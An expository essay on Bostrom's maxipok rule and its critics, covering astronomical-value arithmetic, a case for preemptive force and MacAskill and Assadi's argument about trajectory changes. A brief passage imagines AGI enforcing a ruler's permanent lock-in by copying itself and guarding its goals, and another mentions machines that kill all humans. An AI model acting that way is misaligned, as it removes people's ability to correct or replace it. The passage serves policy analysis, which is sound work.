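Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can completely rule out extinction. For example, a change in the structure of empty space might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and be about to destroy the Earth. Since extinction is a possible outcome of every action, someone who follows maximin should choose whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom said meant everyone should start partying. Suppose a government can spend its budget on festivals or on tracking asteroids. Tracking asteroids makes extinction less likely, but maximin ignores how likely an outcome is, so a government following it should pay for the festivals. Jonas's advice to treat a possible disaster as certain has a similar problem, since extinction is possible whatever people do.

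### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom repeated the rule in 2013 and supported it with a calculation like Sagan's, but with a longer future. He supposed that the Earth could support at least a billion people for at least another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, the number of future lives is

$$N = \frac{10^9\ \text{people} \times 10^9\ \text{years}}{100\ \text{years}} = 10^{16}$$

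One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-8}$, so lowering existential risk by that amount would save $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$ lives in expectation, or 100 million.

Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it left out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, he thought the future could hold at least $10^{54}$ years of experience, or about $10^{52}$ lives of a century each. Even someone who gives this larger figure a one-in-a-billion chance of being right should expect $10^{43}$ lives. Ordinary doubt about the figure therefore hardly weakens the argument, and some people will distrust the argument for that reason.

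In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article, Bostrom had used similar numbers to argue that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Ten million years is 1 per cent of a future that lasts a billion years, and a smaller share of a longer one. He wrote, in a phrase that Forethought quotes, that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare.

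The estimate of 100 million lives assumes that a life that never begins is as great a loss as the death of someone alive, as the total view holds, and that future lives are good on average. It also relies on expected value even when the probability is one in 100 million, and it assumes people can know that their action lowers the risk. No one could detect a change that small, and a project that seems to reduce the danger by that much might increase it.

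The calculation also assumes that avoiding a catastrophe now secures the whole billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. One of his points is that Bostrom's reduction applies to the total risk over humanity's entire future, whereas people usually try to reduce the risk over a much shorter period.

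As with Sagan's estimate, a constant risk of extinction makes the expected future much shorter. At 1 per cent a century, the expected number of future lives would be only $10^{11}$, and lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million would save about 1,000 lives rather than 100 million. Bostrom's result requires the risk in later centuries to fall well below one in ten million. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think that the danger is high now but will soon almost disappear.

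### Force against a sovereign state

The 2002 paper also discusses what governments should do if persuasion cannot prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for the self-copying robot that eats the biosphere may already be on the internet, and no defence against it is ready. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers, so someone will eventually release the robot. Most countries agree to monitoring and to temporary limits on the use of assemblers, but some refuse.

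He argued that the others should first put pressure on those countries and then, if nothing else worked, use or threaten force. In such a case, a preemptive strike would be "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", despite the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty. He thought that merely deciding to develop the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression that would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

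He limited this argument to extreme cases in which doing nothing would probably lead to an existential catastrophe. The attackers should use no more force than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the people of the country, many of whom would have little or no responsibility for their leaders' decision. He wanted the public to think about the case in advance, because democracies would find it hard to act before anyone had seen the danger, and the first time it was seen it might kill everyone.

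Émile Torres has cited the passage as a sign that belief in an enormous future could lead people to excuse violence. Schell had raised a similar worry about governments that claim to be defending human survival. But Bostrom's example does not depend on an enormous future. If a country were about to make everyone's death likely, the lives of the eight billion people now alive would be a strong reason to stop it, even on a person-affecting view.

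Combining the passage with Bostrom's 2013 arithmetic makes the worry more serious. Suppose a war would kill ten million people but lower existential risk by one in 100 million. By his estimate, the war would save ten times as many lives as it took. His limits rule out such a war, because doing nothing would be very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But these limits do not follow from maxipok. Someone who cared only about the probability of an okay outcome would have to support the war, so any objection to it has to come from the other moral aims that Bostrom mentioned.

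He also did not explain who should decide that a case is extreme enough. In his example, readers know that the robot works and that no defence is ready. A real government would have to rely on intelligence about a rival, and its attack might start a nuclear war, which came second on Bostrom's list of ways humanity might suddenly die out.

### Beckstead and trajectory changes

Maxipok ignores how good an okay outcome is. This hardly matters if every likely future is either very good or nearly worthless. If the good futures are worth between 99 and 100 and the others between 0 and 1, almost all that matters is getting a good one. But if futures vary evenly from 0 to 100, someone who follows maxipok will try to avoid a future worth 5 and may see no reason to turn one worth 60 into one worth 90. The rule's usefulness depends partly on how large a loss counts as drastic.

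Bostrom accepted this limit. In a remark that Forethought quotes, he wrote that the concept is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible scenarios fall along a continuum between the two, he thought it would be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But he denied that this gives people a special reason to focus on existential risk, because many other actions might also affect that potential.

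Curing a child's blindness, for example, has an immediate benefit, and it might also speed up development slightly if the child grows up to help the country's economy grow. Bostrom's numbers give some reason to treat both benefits as minor, since they are small compared with the value of a future lasting billions of years. But an action could also change the direction of the world's development, which Beckstead called a trajectory change. If the change lasts as long as humanity does, its value scales with the size of the future, just as the value of preventing extinction does. Beckstead regarded an existential catastrophe as one kind of trajectory change, but later writers generally use the term only for the other kinds.

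Few events would qualify as trajectory changes. According to the essay *Past and Future Trajectory Changes*, the effects must matter morally and last extremely long, and the change must not be one that would have happened a little later anyway. If the abolition of slavery was bound to happen eventually, the people who brought it forward by fifty years would have done enormous good without changing humanity's trajectory. If slavery could otherwise have lasted forever, they may have done far more good than they knew.

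In a later discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill used a model in which the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration. People can try to improve the future by making civilisation last longer or by raising the average. He thought the term "existential risk" blurs the two together. A permanent tyranny, for instance, may lower the average without shortening the future.

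### Safety against quality

In January 2026 MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research organisation Forethought published. They compare each action $x$ with a baseline $b$, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let $C$ be an existential catastrophe and $V$ the value of the future, on a scale where a future after a catastrophe is worth 0. For each action they define

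$$P_x = P(\text{not } C \mid x), \qquad K_x = E[V \mid \text{not } C, x]$$

$P_x$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if someone performs action $x$, and $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if they do and no catastrophe happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for the baseline. The expected value of the action is then $P_xK_x$, and its advantage over the baseline is

$$\Delta EV_x = P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

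The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by improving a future without catastrophe. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as making a future without catastrophe 1.25 per cent better.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the conflict between the two terms with a case in which small terrorist groups can build biological weapons that could kill everyone. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government permanently increases authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, then $P_b = 0.99$,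 $P_x = 1$, $K_b = 100$ and $K_x = 95$, so

$$\Delta EV_x = (1 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1 \times (95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4$$

Someone who follows maxipok should support the world government, although it makes the expected future worse. It would be worth forming only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, in which case maxipok would be a reason to oppose it. But a loss of 5 per cent is too small to count, so someone following the rule ignores it.

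The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A world government might also prevent wars and other catastrophes in later centuries, which would raise the value of the future and could outweigh the lost diversity. The case shows that following maxipok can lead to bad decisions, but not how often it does.

### When maxipok would follow

To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi make it more precise. In their version, when the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

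They think this would be true if all likely futures fell into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and no action could produce a future outside them. They call this premise Dichotomy. They also assume that people can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the nearly worthless cluster, and that differences in value within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between them.

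The word "meaningfully" matters because maxipok holds only if people can reduce existential risk by much more than they can improve a future without a catastrophe. If they could lower the risk by only one in 100 million, making the good futures better by one part in 100 million would do about as much good, even if those futures were all nearly equal in value. The tiny reductions in risk that seemed so valuable in Bostrom's calculation are therefore a poor basis for maxipok.

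### Whether good societies become the best ones

One possible defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would eventually approach "the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If this is right, a civilisation that could achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 per cent.

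They reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Nothing forces such a ruler towards any particular kind of society, so the future could have almost any value.

They also consider an economic argument for convergence. A person can enjoy only so many meals and houses, but can always use more money to help others, so even people with a weak wish to do good may spend nearly everything on it once they become enormously rich. But some selfish desires have no limit either. A collector might want as many galaxies as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, their competition can use up any amount of wealth. Other people might try to do good but be wrong about what is good, for example by filling the universe with temples to their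 god.

Someone who believes in convergence could answer that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than just promote a favourite cause, would share their evidence and gradually come to agree. This is possible, but only if most people with power have that wish and remain open to persuasion, which is far too uncertain to support Dichotomy.

### Whether goodness has a ceiling

Another defence is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would almost reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on a restored Earth or elsewhere. Few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. One way to express this is

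$$V(o) = f\left(\sum_i v_i(o)\right)$$

Here $v_i(o)$ is the welfare of person $i$ in outcome $o$, and $f$ is a function that always rises but levels off below some maximum. Once total welfare is high, adding more makes little difference.

The limit would have to be at just the right height. If it is too high, many surviving civilisations will fall well short of it. If it is so low that the world has almost reached it, there is little reason to care about the long-term future. The view also implies that the welfare of ancient societies or distant aliens affects what people should do today, because that welfare changes how close the universe is to the limit.

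Suffering causes a further problem, because making a hell ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, while making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it ten times better. If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, very bad futures can differ enormously in value, so they will not cluster near zero.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that people could reach about $10^{22}$ star systems. If one solar system is enough for a nearly ideal society, then using all of them to cause suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the ideal society is good. Even a tiny chance of this would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so the view would support extinction, the opposite of maxipok. One could reply that such a future is very unlikely because few beings would want to create it, but the chance would have to be below about one in $10^{22}$ to avoid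 this conclusion.

### Whether only the best counts

The last defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible good "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure from each unit of energy. Most futures would be worth almost nothing compared with one devoted to producing valorium.

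The evidence they discuss is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described a similar ecstasy during epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations usually grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus that causes them. A lamp that gives off twice as much light does not look twice as bright, and pleasure may work in a similar way.

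MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as their best experiences and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests that they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best. But humans may be unable to imagine such experiences, and they did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this defence, but they do not think it would establish Dichotomy even if true.

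### Dividing the universe, and being unsure

Their first general argument is that different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose only valorium has much value. If one group devotes 30 per cent of all resources to producing it and the others produce nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. Depending on the share, the future could be worth anything from 0 to 100 per cent of the maximum. People might also be able to influence the share, for example by giving better moral views slightly more influence when space settlement begins.

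This works best if there are only a few groups. If thousands of independent groups divided the universe among themselves, their successes and failures might average out, so nearly every surviving future would have about the same value. The possible futures would then form two clusters after all, one at extinction and one near the average. MacAskill and Assadi could reply that many of the groups might share the same institutions or beliefs, so an early change would affect them all.

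Their second general argument is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone thinks the values of possible futures are as likely to form two clusters as to be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they are spread evenly, 80 per cent of futures are worth between 10 and 90. The person should therefore give this middle range a probability of about 40 per cent, and should no longer expect two clear clusters.

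This conclusion would be too hasty if the best futures were far better on the theory that implies Dichotomy, because that theory would dominate the calculation even if it was unlikely to be true. But philosophers have no agreed way to compare value between moral theories. MacAskill and Assadi also warn that this method leads to extreme results. Someone who lets a theory dominate because it makes the best future a thousand times better should also consider one that makes it a hundred thousand times better, and then ten billion times. If each new theory is not much less likely than the one before, the expected value has no limit. Bostrom's estimates have a related weakness, since a one-in-a-billion chance of $10^{52}$ lives outweighs a certainty of $10^{16}$.

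### What else could last

Someone could reject Dichotomy but still defend a narrow focus by arguing that only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, and that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values would eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that, instead of maxipok, this argument would support maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives in any form, including a civilisation of machines that had killed all the humans.

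They also think other changes could last. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, though they give no calculation. Lock-in could happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. A ruler could have such a system enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, it could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check its goals against an earlier version for changes.

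The other way is through space settlement. The distances between stars may make a settled star system much easier to defend than to attack, and its defenders could also threaten to destroy its resources. The groups that arrived first could then keep their territory, and their values with it, for as long as they lasted.

On this account, temporary power can become permanent. A dictator who expects to rule for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain AGI before those twenty years are over. However, even if a system's basic goals were copied exactly and never changed, the system would keep learning about the world, and what it learned might change how it understood those goals.

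MacAskill and Assadi would replace the single aim of reducing existential risk with a broader list of "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. One approach is to postpone irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming territory in space or clauses that require governments to renew major treaties. Another is to improve the decisions themselves, for example by preventing any one company or country from controlling AGI.

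### Whether anyone can refute a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier helped to define existential catastrophe by expected value, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum to a shorter version of the paper, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. He argued that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). In his view, nobody expects such a rule to be right every time, so it is better to ask how often it gives good advice compared with other rules the same people might have followed.

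Cotton-Barratt thought MacAskill and Assadi were arguing mostly against what he called strong maxipok, the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should use the rule as a guide. He had argued against that claim himself. Before giving up the rule of thumb, he would want practical guidance for finding something better, not just proof that better actions exist.

He also found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Perhaps most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so someone who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The world government in the example would be an exception.

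The objection fairly represents what Bostrom wrote about rules of thumb, but he also wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for people concerned with humanity as a whole. That claim about priorities can be wrong, and MacAskill and Assadi give good reasons to doubt it. Whether people would do better without the rule is a separate question, which depends on how often cases like that of the world government come up and whether people would recognise them.

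*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* compares two views about giving priority to the distant future. The usual case rests on a few large risks and applies to a few kinds of decision. The more expansive view is that there are many ways to improve the distant future, and that they should guide nearly every important choice. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

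Maxipok may also be easier for people to follow together. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant, OscarD, suggested that preventing extinction attracts more allies than changing the values of the future. This makes prevention easier, but it leaves fewer people working on values, so one more person might achieve more there. MacAskill agreed with this framing. But people who try to improve the future disagree about what would improve it. Two people who both want to stop an asteroid could still lobby for opposite clauses in the same treaty and cancel each other out.
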